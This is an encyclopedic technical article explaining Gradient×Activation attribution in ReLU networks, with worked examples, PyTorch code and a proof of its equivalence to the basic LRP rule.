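# Gradient×Activation attribution and its relation to layer-wise relevance propagation in ReLU networks

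## ReLU networks, gradients and attribution scores

Gradient×Activation is a way to explain a single output of a neural network by scoring each input or internal unit. The score is the input's or unit's value multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to that value. Researchers use these scores to find, for example, which pixels of a photograph raised a classifier's score for "dog", or which internal units of a language model raised one word's score relative to another's. In networks that contain only affine layers, rectified linear units and max-pooling, the scores equal those of the simplest rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which redistributes the output backward through the network in proportional shares, without using derivatives.

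### What a ReLU network computes

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant, its bias, to get its pre-activation. A nonlinear function turns the pre-activation into the activation, which is passed to the next layer. The input layer's activations are the input values. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, write a whole layer as h = σ(Wh′ + b), where h′ holds the previous layer's activations, W the weights and b the biases, and σ is the nonlinear function. Without σ, any stack of layers would be equivalent to one affine function, that is, a weighted sum plus a constant.

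The rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes max(0, z), where z is its pre-activation. It leaves positive pre-activations unchanged and sets all others to zero. A ReLU is active when its output is positive and inactive when its output is zero. Image networks often add max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in a small group of units.

The following network is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, three ReLUs and one output:

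- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₃ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂)
- y = 3h₁ − h₂ + 2h₃

At the input x = (3, 1), the pre-activations are 3, 4 and −2, so the activations are 3, 4 and 0. The output is 9 − 4 + 0 = 5.

The last layer of a classifier usually has no ReLU. It outputs one unbounded number per class, the logit, and softmax (for several classes) or sigmoid (for one) converts logits into probabilities. Attribution methods are usually applied to the logit. A class's probability can rise because other classes' scores fell, which is why Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used unnormalised class scores to generate images typical of a class. Probabilities also saturate. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, give the example of a sigmoid applied to x₁ + x₂. When both inputs are zero the sigmoid outputs 0.5, so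 it can rise by at most 0.5. If x₁ is 100 and x₂ is 0, their method assigns the full 0.5 to x₁. If both are 100, each gets 0.25, although x₁ adds as much to the logit as before.

### The gradient, and where it stays constant

The gradient of an output is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each input. Each partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes and the others stay fixed. The chain rule gives each derivative as a sum over all paths from the input to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights and the derivatives of its nonlinear functions, as Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) explain in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. The derivative of a ReLU is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not, so paths through an inactive unit contribute nothing to the gradient.

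In the example network, three paths lead from x₁ to y. The path through h₁ contributes 1 × 1 × 3 = 3, the path through h₂ contributes 1 × 1 × (−1) = −1, and the path through the inactive h₃ contributes −1 × 0 × 2 = 0. The derivative of y with respect to x₁ is the sum of these contributions, 2. For x₂, the sum is −3 − 1 + 0 = −4.

Listing every path is impractical in a network of realistic size because the number of paths multiplies with each layer. Backpropagation obtains the same sums by applying the chain rule from the output backward. In the example, the derivatives of y with respect to the hidden units are the output weights, (3, −1, 2). Because h₃ is inactive, the ReLU sets its entry to 0, and multiplying by the first layer's weights then gives the derivatives with respect to the inputs, (2, −4). A single backward pass thus produces the derivative with respect to every input and every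 hidden unit. Training uses the same procedure to compute the derivatives of an error measure with respect to the weights. For an explanation, the weights stay fixed and the relevant derivatives are those of a chosen output with respect to activations. Backpropagation also works through max-pooling, where the derivative is 1 for the unit with the largest value and 0 for the rest of its group.

A ReLU multiplies its pre-activation by 1 or by 0. As long as the same units remain active, then, the whole network is one affine function of its input. Huchette and colleagues write that function as y = Tx + t. The matrix T is the product of the layers' weight matrices, with a row of zeros for each inactive unit, and t collects what the biases add. For the example at (3, 1):

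y = 3(x₁ − x₂ + 1) − (x₁ + x₂) = 2x₁ − 4x₂ + 3

The coefficients 2 and −4 are the gradient again. They hold for every input that activates h₁ and h₂ but not h₃, and other inputs come under other formulas:

| Active units | Inputs | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| h₁, h₂ | x₂ ≤ x₁ and x₂ > −x₁ | 2x₁ − 4x₂ + 3 |
| h₁, h₂, h₃ | x₁ < x₂ < x₁ + 1 and x₂ > −x₁ | −2x₂ + 3 |
| h₂, h₃ | x₂ ≥ x₁ + 1 and x₂ > −x₁ | −3x₁ + x₂ |
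| h₁ | x₂ ≤ x₁ and x₂ ≤ −x₁ | 3x₁ − 3x₂ + 3 |
| h₁, h₃ | x₁ < x₂ < x₁ + 1 and x₂ ≤ −x₁ | x₁ − x₂ + 3 |
| h₃ | x₂ ≥ x₁ + 1 and x₂ ≤ −x₁ | −2x₁ + 2x₂ |

Three ReLUs allow eight on-off patterns, but h₁ and h₃ can never both be inactive, which leaves six. Alexandr and Montúfar (2025), in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, call the set of inputs that share a pattern an activation region. Each region is a polyhedron, and together the regions tile the input space. A linear region, the better-known term, can cover several activation regions when neighbouring patterns give the same affine function, but that doesn't happen here.

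The output is continuous across a border between regions, but the gradient generally jumps. For example, when the input moves up from (3, 1) past the line x₂ = x₁, h₃ switches on and the output's derivative with respect to x₁ drops from 2 to 0. The derivative may not exist on the border itself. The usual convention, which Simonyan and colleagues follow, sets the derivative of a ReLU to 0 when its pre-activation is 0.

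How far one gradient stays valid therefore depends on how finely the regions divide the input space. In the worst case, the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Huchette and colleagues construct a network with one input and four ReLUs per layer whose output zigzags through 4ᴸ linear pieces after L layers. Typical networks have far fewer regions. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that the average number of regions along a line grows in proportion to the number of neurons and the length of the line, and that exponential growth requires very special weights. Even with proportional growth, a large network has a great many borders between regions. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) fed successive video frames of a weightlifter to the image classifier VGG-16 and found that the gradient of the "barbell"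 output changed much more quickly than the output itself.

### Sensitivity and contribution

An attribution is a signed score for each input or unit, meant to measure its contribution to one output. For images, researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap, with one colour for features that raise the output and another for features that lower it. The gradient also gives each input a signed number, but that number is not necessarily the input's contribution to the output.

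Simonyan and colleagues began with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of pixels plus a bias, and took the size of a pixel's weight as its importance. For a deep network, they replaced the weights with the gradient of the score at the given image. Their saliency map shows the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel, or the largest absolute value across the channels of a colour image. Bright spots mark the pixels where a small change affects the score most.

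The gradient measures sensitivity, which is what some applications need. Weather forecasters have long computed how a forecast depends on small changes in the initial conditions, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats gradient saliency as the machine-learning counterpart of that calculation. One of its test cases is the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable chaotic model whose trajectories circle around two lobes. Saliency is weak on the lobes and peaks between them, where a small change can send a trajectory to the other lobe. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail, exploit the same kind of sensitivity.

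A feature's gradient does not measure how much of the current output the feature supplies, as a simple example from Ancona and colleagues shows. A linear model predicts an investor's total capital in ten years from two investments: C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar in x₂ adds nearly ten times as much to the predicted capital as an extra dollar in x₁. If the investor has $100,000 in x₁ and $1,000 in x₂, the predicted capital is $115,000, with $105,000 from x₁ and $10,000 from x₂. (The paper misprints the last figure as $1,000, which does not fit its total.) The product of gradient and input therefore ranks x₁ first, even though x₂ has the larger gradient.

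The two rankings serve different purposes. An investor deciding where to put another dollar should look at the derivatives, and one who wants to know where the $115,000 comes from should look at the products. Ancona and colleagues hold that an explanation should usually account for the total, as the products do. They also write that the two tasks converge when the model is linear, which is hard to reconcile with this example, since it is linear and gives opposite rankings. All the contribution methods they compare do give the same answer for linear models, because the derivative is the same however much an investor puts in, so multiplying it by the amount gives the exact contribution. In a ReLU network, the derivative is only guaranteed to stay constant within one region.

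The meanings of "local" and "global" differ between authors. Ancona and colleagues call attribution "local" when it measures sensitivity and "global" when it measures contribution. Samek and colleagues call any explanation of a single prediction "local", even one that measures contributions, and use "global" for explanations that describe the model as a whole.

### Baselines and completeness

When we say that an investment supplied $105,000, we are comparing the actual case with one in which the investor put in nothing. The comparison value, called the baseline, is often zero, but a different baseline can change which investment contributes more. Suppose the investor would have put $95,000 into x₁ anyway, so the baseline is $95,000 for x₁ and zero for x₂. Then x₁ contributes 1.05 × 5,000 = $5,250, which is less than the $10,000 that x₂ still contributes.

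Networks have no such obvious alternative. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) suggests a black image for vision models and an all-zero embedding vector for text, where an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word. For images, the meaning of zero depends on preprocessing. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on images from which they had subtracted the average, so an input of zeros represents the average training image rather than a black one. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, where they treat the reference as a point at which the classifier's output is zero and the classifier is maximally uncertain.

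Given a baseline, completeness is the requirement that the attributions sum to the output minus the output at the baseline. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) uses completeness to distinguish attribution methods from plain gradients, but defines it slightly differently, with the attributions summing approximately to the output itself. The two definitions agree only if the output at the baseline is zero. In the example network, the output at the baseline x = (0, 0) is y = 3 because of the bias of h₁. Complete attributions for the input (3, 1) must therefore sum to 5 − 3 = 2, and a method that distributes the full 5 over the two inputs attributes to them part of the output that comes from a bias.

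Completeness alone does not make attribution scores sensible. Bach and colleagues show this with a linear classifier, dividing its score among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each term. If the terms are 6 and −4, the score is 2 and the shares are 1.2 and 0.8. The shares sum to the score, but the second input gets a positive share even though its term lowered the score.

A further requirement, called Sensitivity-(a), concerns contributions despite its name. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that if an input differs from the baseline in exactly one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must receive a nonzero score. Gradients can fail this test. At the input (1, 1.5), all three ReLUs of the example are active, and both y and its derivative with respect to x₁ are 0. At the baseline (0, 1.5), y is 1.5, so the change in x₁ accounts for the entire difference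 in output. Multiplying the derivative by x₁ still gives a score of 0.

### Dates and names

Simonyan and colleagues published their saliency maps in December 2013 and credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar idea from 2010. They used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition and reached a top-5 error of 46.4% with a network trained only on image labels. The winner, which had been trained for localisation, reached 29.9%. In July 2015 Bach and colleagues introduced LRP, which they defined by constraints on how relevance passes from layer to layer. They pointed out that their redistribution formula works even for activation functions that have no derivative. In 2016 Shrikumar and colleagues observed that multiplying the gradient by the input improved saliency maps substantially, and interpreted the product as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input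 to zero. Their short paper was mainly a proposal for a competing method, DeepLIFT, but in it they also argued that LRP reduces to this product when all activation functions are piecewise linear. The product's initial appeal was largely visual, and Ancona and colleagues caution that some of the added sharpness may come from the image itself.

The product now has several names. Gradient\*Input and Input×Gradient both refer to the input layer. Gradient×Activation is more general and includes hidden units, which the derivation by Shrikumar and colleagues already covered. In work on language models, attribution patching gives the same quantity, up to sign, when it is used to estimate the effect of setting an activation to zero.

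## How Gradient×Activation is computed and what the product measures

For a unit with activation a, the Gradient×Activation score with respect to an output y is

a · ∂y/∂a

where the derivative is the one at the input under study. At the input layer, this is Gradient×Input.

Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, describe a routine that attribution methods of this kind share. The user runs the input forward through the network, selects one output, and computes the scores in a backward pass. For Gradient×Activation, the backward pass is ordinary backpropagation, and the only extra step is to multiply each activation by its derivative. In the Python library PyTorch, the whole calculation for the example network takes a few lines:

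```python
import torch

W = torch.tensor([[1., -1.], [1., 1.], [-1., 1.]])
b = torch.tensor([1., 0., 0.])
v = torch.tensor([3., -1., 2.])

x = torch.tensor([3., 1.], requires_grad=True)
h = torch.relu(W @ x + b)                # forward pass: (3, 4, 0)
y = v @ h                                # the output to explain: 5
gx, gh = torch.autograd.grad(y, (x, h))  # backward pass

print(x * gx)                            # input scores: (6, -4)
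print(h * gh)                            # hidden scores: (9, -4, 0)
```

The results for the example, with the bias of h₁ added as a row of its own, are:

| Quantity | Value | Derivative of y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| x₂ | 1 | −4 | −4 |
| Bias of h₁ | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| h₁ | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| h₂ | 4 | −1 | −4 |
| h₃ | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The hidden scores sum to 5, which is the output. The input scores sum to 2, and the remaining 3 is the score of the bias.

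The unit h₃ scores zero although its gradient is 2, because it is inactive at this input and adds nothing to the output.

### Choosing the output to explain

Backpropagation has to start from a single number. For a classifier, this is usually the logit of the correct or predicted class. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) defines the method for either a logit or a softmax probability, and the two give different scores.

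Suppose the example network ends in a sigmoid. At y = 5 the sigmoid outputs about 0.993 and its slope is about 0.0066, so the input scores shrink from 6 and −4 to about 0.040 and −0.027. Their ratio stays the same, but saturation makes the scores tiny and hard to compare with those for another input.

With softmax over several classes, even the ranking of units can change. Write R_k for a unit's score when the target is the logit of class k, and p_k for the probability of that class. The chain rule then gives the unit's score for the probability of class c as

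p_c · (R_c − Σ_k p_k R_k)

A unit that raises all logits by the same amount therefore scores zero, although its score for each separate logit is positive. Zero is the correct score when the target is a probability, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. Shrikumar and colleagues get the same cancellation without the shrinkage by subtracting the average of each unit's last-layer weights over all classes from each of those weights. This leaves the softmax output unchanged and, in effect, makes the target the class's logit minus the average logit.

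The difference between two logits is a better target for explaining why the network preferred one class to another. Differentiation is linear, so a unit's score for this difference is its score for the first logit minus its score for the second. A unit with a score of 3 for "dog" and 2.5 for "wolf" scores 0.5 for "dog" minus "wolf". If there are only two classes, a unit's score for the probability p of one class is its score for that class's logit minus the other's, multiplied by p(1 − p).

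### Adding up channels and embedding dimensions

A colour pixel has three input values, and a word in a language model is represented by an embedding with hundreds or thousands. To get one score per pixel, Shrikumar and colleagues added the scores of the red, green and blue channels. For a word, adding the scores across the embedding's dimensions gives the dot product of the embedding and the gradient with respect to it. Adding signed scores leaves the total over the whole input unchanged, but large terms can cancel. For example, channel scores of 5, −4 and 0 give a pixel score of 1. Adding their absolute values would give 9, which prevents cancellation but no longer distinguishes support for the class from evidence against it.

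Some inputs use several numbers to encode a choice. In the DNA experiments of Shrikumar and colleagues, each position has four inputs, one for each base. The input for the base that is present is 1, and the others are 0. The product at each position is then the gradient for the base that is present. Since exactly one input is 1, the same function can be written with different weights. A unit with weights 12, 10, 10 and 10 and a bias of −10 has the same output for every valid input as one with weights 2, 0, 0 and 0 and no bias. If the derivative of the output with respect to that unit is 1, a position holding the second base scores 10 with the first set of weights and 0 with the second.

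The discrepancy arises because four zero inputs would represent a position with no base, which never occurs in the data. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend subtracting the average of the four weights from each weight and adding it to the bias. Both versions then have weights 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 and a bias of 0.5, and an all-zero input represents the average over the four bases.

### The effect of setting a unit to zero

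The product estimates how much the output would fall if the unit's activation were zero. For a small change from a to a′, the first-order Taylor approximation is

y(a′) ≈ y(a) + (a′ − a) · ∂y/∂a

Setting a′ = 0 and rearranging gives

y(a) − y(0) ≈ a · ∂y/∂a

The approximation assumes the slope stays constant as a goes to zero. It is exact whenever the output is an affine function of a over that range, which is always the case at the last hidden layer of a network with an affine output. In the example, y = 3h₁ − h₂ + 2h₃. Setting h₁ to zero lowers y by 9, from 5 to −4, which matches h₁'s score of 9. Setting h₂ to zero raises y by 4, from 5 to 9, which matches h₂'s score of −4.

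Setting an input to zero can switch ReLUs on or off along the way, so the input's score may not match the change in output. In the example, setting x₂ to zero raises the output from 5 to 9, as its score of −4 implies, because the same units stay active. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 5 to 1, a drop of 4, although its score is 6. The output falls at the predicted rate of 2 as x₁ goes from 3 to 1, but then h₃ switches on and the output stays flat until x₁ reaches zero. The score is 6 because it is the initial slope of 2 multiplied by the full distance of 3.

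Koenen and Wright apply the Taylor approximation to all inputs at once. The sum of the input scores then estimates f(x) − f(0), where f is the network's function. To interpret the scores as a decomposition of the full output f(x), they drop both f(0) and the approximation error. In the example, f(0) is 3, more than half of the output. Zero has a definite meaning for a hidden ReLU, because the unit outputs zero whenever it is inactive, but an all-zero input to the network is not always a neutral baseline.

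### What the biases receive

In a ReLU network, the scores also have an exact relation to the output, which follows from what happens to the scores at a ReLU and at an affine layer.

Let z be the pre-activation of a ReLU and a its activation. If the unit is active, a equals z and y has the same derivative with respect to both, so z · ∂y/∂z equals a · ∂y/∂a. If the unit is inactive, ∂y/∂z and a are both zero, so both products are zero. For h₃, the products are −2 × 0 and 0 × 2. Software can therefore compute the scores on either side of a ReLU and get the same result, even though the gradients may differ, as they do for h₃. Curved functions such as the sigmoid lack this property. A sigmoid with a pre-activation of 0 outputs 0.5, so the product is zero before the sigmoid and usually nonzero after it.

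For the affine step, write the pre-activation of unit j as z_j = Σ_i w_ji a_i + b_j, where the a_i are the activations of the layer below. Multiply both sides by ∂y/∂z_j and add up over all units j of the layer. By the chain rule, Σ_j w_ji · ∂y/∂z_j is the derivative with respect to a_i. The bias b_j is added directly to z_j, so both have the same derivative. The result is

Σ_j z_j · ∂y/∂z_j = Σ_i a_i · ∂y/∂a_i + Σ_j b_j · ∂y/∂b_j

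The total score of a layer thus equals the total score of the layer below plus the scores of the biases in between. Max-pooling leaves the total unchanged because the largest value passes through with a derivative of 1. At the output the score is y × 1 = y. Working down from there to the inputs gives

y = Σ_i x_i · ∂y/∂x_i + Σ_j b_j · ∂y/∂b_j

where the second sum covers every bias in the network. In the example this is 5 = (6 − 4) + 3.

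The biases' share of the output depends on which units are active. At the input (1, 3), h₁ is inactive, so its bias scores zero. The gradient is (−3, 1), so the input scores are −3 and 3, which sum to the output of 0. Completeness with a zero baseline would require a sum of 0 − 3 = −3. The input scores at (3, 1) satisfied completeness only because the straight line from there to (0, 0) stays within one region.

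### Euler's theorem and the full-gradient

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove the same identity from the way ReLU networks scale. A function f is positively homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its inputs by a positive number α multiplies its output by αᵏ. Euler's theorem states that wherever such a function is differentiable,

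Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i = k · f(x)

If f is homogeneous of degree k, meaning f(αx) = αᵏ f(x) for α > 0, then differentiating both sides with respect to α and setting α = 1 gives Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ = k f(x). The input scores xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ therefore sum to k times the output, which equals the output only when k = 1. For example, y = x₁x₂ has degree 2, and each input's score is x₁x₂, so the scores sum to 2y.

A ReLU network without biases is homogeneous of degree 1, since weighted sums, ReLUs and max-pooling all scale with their inputs. Without its bias, the example network outputs 2 at (3, 1) and 4 at (6, 2). The input scores at (3, 1) are still 6 and −4, which now sum to the output. To include biases, Srinivas and Fleuret treat each one as a weight on an extra input set to 1. The network is then homogeneous in the original and extra inputs together, so Euler's theorem gives the identity with its bias terms.

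"Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization" defines the full-gradient as the output's gradient with respect to the inputs, together with each bias multiplied by the output's derivative with respect to that bias. It includes the biases because the input scores can miss part of the output. The paper gives the example y = a − ReLU(b − x), with a = b = 1 and x = 2. The ReLU is inactive, so the input's gradient and score are both zero, but the output is 1. The full-gradient assigns that 1 to the constant a.

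Bias terms can matter a good deal in large networks. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages stored during training, also adds constants to them, and Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these constants are often much larger than the network's explicit biases. They extend the decomposition to curved nonlinearities by adding another bias term, equal to the nonlinearity's output minus the product of its pre-activation and derivative. This makes the sum exact by construction, but the added term changes with the input.

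The paper also proves a limit on what any saliency map can do, where a saliency map has one number per input feature. It concerns two properties:

- **Weak dependence:** within a region where the network is one affine function, the map stays the same wherever the input lies.
- **Completeness:** some fixed rule recovers the output from the map and the input. This is looser than the usual requirement, since the rule need not be a sum. A second version recovers the difference from a baseline's output and may also use the baseline and its map.

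Srinivas and Fleuret show that no saliency map can have both properties for piecewise-linear functions in general. An affine function of D inputs has D + 1 parameters (D weights and a bias), but the map has only D numbers. Different affine functions must therefore share a map, and no rule can recover two different outputs from the same map and the same input. The argument holds only if the map varies continuously with the weights and the bias. Srinivas and Fleuret do not state this condition in their proof, but the usual gradient maps satisfy it.

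In a network with biases, Gradient×Input has neither weak dependence nor completeness, because its scores change with the input inside a linear region and leave out the bias term. The plain gradient has weak dependence but not completeness. Without biases, the two properties no longer conflict, because the gradient is constant within a region and its dot product with the input is the output.

For images, Srinivas and Fleuret condense the full-gradient into a single heatmap, FullGrad. They take absolute values of the input scores and of the bias terms in each convolutional channel, rescale each map to the range from 0 to 1, enlarge it to the size of the image and add the maps. The scores then no longer sum exactly to the network's output. In tests on ImageNet photographs, blackening the pixels that FullGrad ranked least salient changed the output of a VGG-16 network less than blackening those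 chosen by plain gradients, Grad-CAM and two other methods. FullGrad did worse in a test that turned a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, where the sign of a score matters. A version without absolute values did much better on that test but worse on the main ones.

### Networks without biases

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, propose removing the network's biases. Gradient×Input then satisfies completeness with a zero baseline, since an input of zeros gives an output of zero. It also equals Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input, because the gradient of a bias-free network is the same all along the path from zero. One gradient evaluation therefore replaces the 20 to 300 that Integrated Gradients normally needs. Hesse and colleagues wanted this speed for training,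 where a penalty on unwanted attributions requires new scores at every step.

They trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases and compared Gradient×Input with a numerical estimate of Integrated Gradients:

| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Mean relative difference between methods with biases | Mean relative difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
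| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The remaining differences between the two methods come from the numerical estimate. The methods disagreed widely in the ordinary networks, so the bias-free result does not apply to a network with biases. Hesse and colleagues do not claim that the accuracy loss is always small, and they advise checking it for each model.

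In one test of how well the scores rank the parts of an image, the least important features were blurred first to see how high the target logit stayed. On the bias-free AlexNet, Gradient×Input scored 7.38, against 3.87 for the plain gradient and 3.81 for a random order, where higher is better. Multiplying by the input clearly helped on this test, but on one of the other three measures the plain gradient did slightly better, with 11.25 against 11.68 for Gradient×Input, where lower is better.

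Removing biases changes the model's behaviour as well as its explanations. Without biases, multiplying a preprocessed image by a positive constant, which alters its contrast, multiplies all logits by the same constant and leaves the predicted class unchanged. The bias-free AlexNet kept its accuracy as contrast fell, while the ordinary AlexNet lost much of its accuracy. But removing biases also builds in the zero baseline, and features with values near zero tend to get low scores even where their absence or darkness is informative.

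### Averaging the gradient first: Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Hidden scores can be computed in image networks, where a convolutional layer applies each filter at every position of the image. The activations of one filter form a grid called its feature map. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) combines these maps into a heatmap for a chosen output, which is usually a class's logit but can also be a word in a caption or an answer to a question about the image.

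Let A^k_ij be the activation of filter k at position (i, j). Grad-CAM first averages the derivative ∂y/∂A^k_ij over all positions to get one weight α_k per filter. The heatmap at each position is then

ReLU(Σ_k α_k · A^k_ij)

Selvaraju and colleagues apply a final ReLU to remove negative values, because they want to show only what supports the class. The last convolutional layer of VGG has a 14 × 14 grid, so the heatmap must be enlarged to cover the image.

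Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, object to the averaging. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own derivative before adding up over filters:

Σ_k A^k_ij · ∂y/∂A^k_ij

This is Gradient×Activation at a convolutional layer, with the scores summed over channels.

Gradient×Activation and Grad-CAM can disagree about which positions support a class. Suppose one filter has activations of 4 and 1 at two positions, with derivatives of −1 and 3. The Gradient×Activation products are −4 and 3, so the first position lowers the output and the second raises it. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by the average derivative, which is 1. Its map is therefore 4 and 1, with the higher value at the position that lowers the output.

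Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM shows the actual terms of the class score when it is applied to the last convolutional layer and a single fully connected layer follows. The logit is then a weighted sum of the activations plus a bias, so the scores are exact, as they are for h₁, h₂ and h₃ in the example. If the network instead averages each feature map before its final layer, as ResNets do, the derivative is the same at every position in a map. Grad-CAM's averaging of the derivative then changes nothing, and the two methods give the same heatmap after rescaling. Neither method has a guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers. Where there is a guarantee, it applies only to positions in the feature map. Each position depends on a patch of the image that can be large, so an enlarged heatmap does not establish which pixels the network used.

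To measure the effect of averaging, Draelos and Carin trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer without pooling. On the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, Grad-CAM's mean distance from the true terms ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the class and the network. HiResCAM's distance was zero, as expected from the proof.

Grad-CAM's heatmaps nevertheless overlapped slightly more with the labelled objects. The average overlap was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM on the ResNet variant, and 29.4% and 28.9% on the DenseNet variant. Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of heatmaps and, for most classes, judged Grad-CAM's to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. Draelos and Carin consider these qualities useful for locating objects, but they reject overlap as a test of an explanation. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a correct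 heatmap highlights the tracks and overlaps poorly with the train.

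## Why it equals the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation

At every layer of a ReLU network, the Gradient×Activation scores and the scores of the biases above that layer add up to the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the idea that the output can be divided up in this way. It passes shares of the output, called relevance, backward from layer to layer to the inputs. Its basic rule uses activations, weights and biases but no derivatives, yet in a ReLU network it gives the same scores as Gradient×Activation.

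### Conservation

Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints rather than by a formula. Each unit passes its relevance to the units that feed into it, in messages that travel along the connections. Write R_j for the relevance of unit j and R_i←j for the message from j to a unit i in the layer below. The constraints are:

- The messages that a unit sends add up to its relevance: Σ_i R_i←j = R_j.
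- A unit's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives: R_i = Σ_j R_i←j.

The output unit receives no messages, so its relevance equals the output. The total relevance is therefore the same in every layer, a property called conservation.

Many rules satisfy these constraints. In the example network at (3, 1), a rule must divide the output unit's relevance of 5 among h₁, h₂ and h₃. It could give each of them 5/3, or give all 5 to h₃, which is inactive. Bach and colleagues mention an optional extra constraint that, when a unit's pre-activation and relevance are positive, a larger positive contribution to that unit may not receive a smaller message. Both splits satisfy this constraint too, since only h₁ makes a positive contribution here. They present LRP as a family of algorithms, from which a user has to choose one.

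Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, formulate this choice as an optimisation problem with conservation as the constraint. Each rule corresponds to a reference pattern that the flow of relevance should match. For the basic rule, the reference is the set of signed contributions that units make to one another in the forward pass.

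### The basic rule, LRP-0

In the forward pass, unit i adds a_i w_ji to the pre-activation of unit j, where a_i is its activation and w_ji the weight of the connection. LRP-0 sends relevance back in the same proportions:

R_i←j = (a_i w_ji / z_j) · R_j

Here z_j = Σ_i w_ji a_i + b_j is the pre-activation, including the bias. Koenen and Wright call this the simple rule, and other papers call it the z-rule. An input whose contribution has the opposite sign to z_j receives a message of the opposite sign to R_j.

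The bias is one of the terms in z_j, so its share of the relevance is b_j/z_j. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, treat each bias as the weight of an extra input whose activation is always 1. Bach and colleagues send no message to the bias. They note that the ordinary inputs together receive R_j · (1 − b_j/z_j), and that the bias absorbs or injects the difference. It absorbs relevance if it has the same sign as the pre-activation. If it has the opposite sign, the inputs' messages add up to more than R_j. Conservation therefore holds exactly only if the biases count as recipients.

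The activation function does not appear in the rule. As Bach and colleagues observe, it affects the size of R_j, because the layer above assigns relevance according to the unit's output. Once R_j is fixed, the rule divides it the same way whatever the unit's activation function.

For the example network, LRP-0 starts with a relevance of 5 at the output. The hidden units contributed 9, −4 and 0 to that 5, so they receive 9/5, −4/5 and 0/5 of it, which is 9, −4 and 0. Next, h₁ has a pre-activation of 3, made up of 3 from x₁, −1 from x₂ and 1 from its bias, and it divides its relevance of 9 in those proportions. The pre-activation of h₂ is 4, with 3 from x₁ and 1 from x₂. The messages are:

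| Unit | Relevance | To x₁ | To x₂ | To the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 9 | 9 | −3 | 3 |
| h₂ | −4 | −3 | −1 | none |
| h₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Total | 5 | 6 | −4 | 3 |

The inputs end up with 6 and −4 and the bias with 3, exactly as they do under Gradient×Activation.

### Proof by induction

The claim is that R_j = a_j · ∂y/∂a_j for every unit j in the network, where y is the output. The proof starts at the output and works down one layer at a time.

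At the output the relevance is y, and y · ∂y/∂y is also y, so the claim holds there. Now suppose it holds for every unit j in some layer. A unit i in the layer below then receives

R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ji / z_j) · R_j = Σ_j (a_i w_ji / z_j) · a_j · ∂y/∂a_j

If unit j is an active ReLU, its activation a_j equals its pre-activation z_j, and the two cancel. If it is inactive, a_j is zero and the whole term vanishes. This leaves

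R_i = a_i · Σ_(active j) w_ji · ∂y/∂a_j

A ReLU's derivative is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not, so the sum equals ∂y/∂a_i by the chain rule. Therefore R_i = a_i · ∂y/∂a_i, and the claim holds for the lower layer too. If we treat a bias b_j as a weight on a constant input of 1, the same step gives it a relevance of b_j · ∂y/∂b_j.

LRP-0 computes the message from h₁ to x₁ as (3 × 1 / 3) × 9, where the 9 is h₁'s activation of 3 times its derivative of 3. The activation cancels the denominator, leaving the input times the weight times the derivative, or 3 × 1 × 3.

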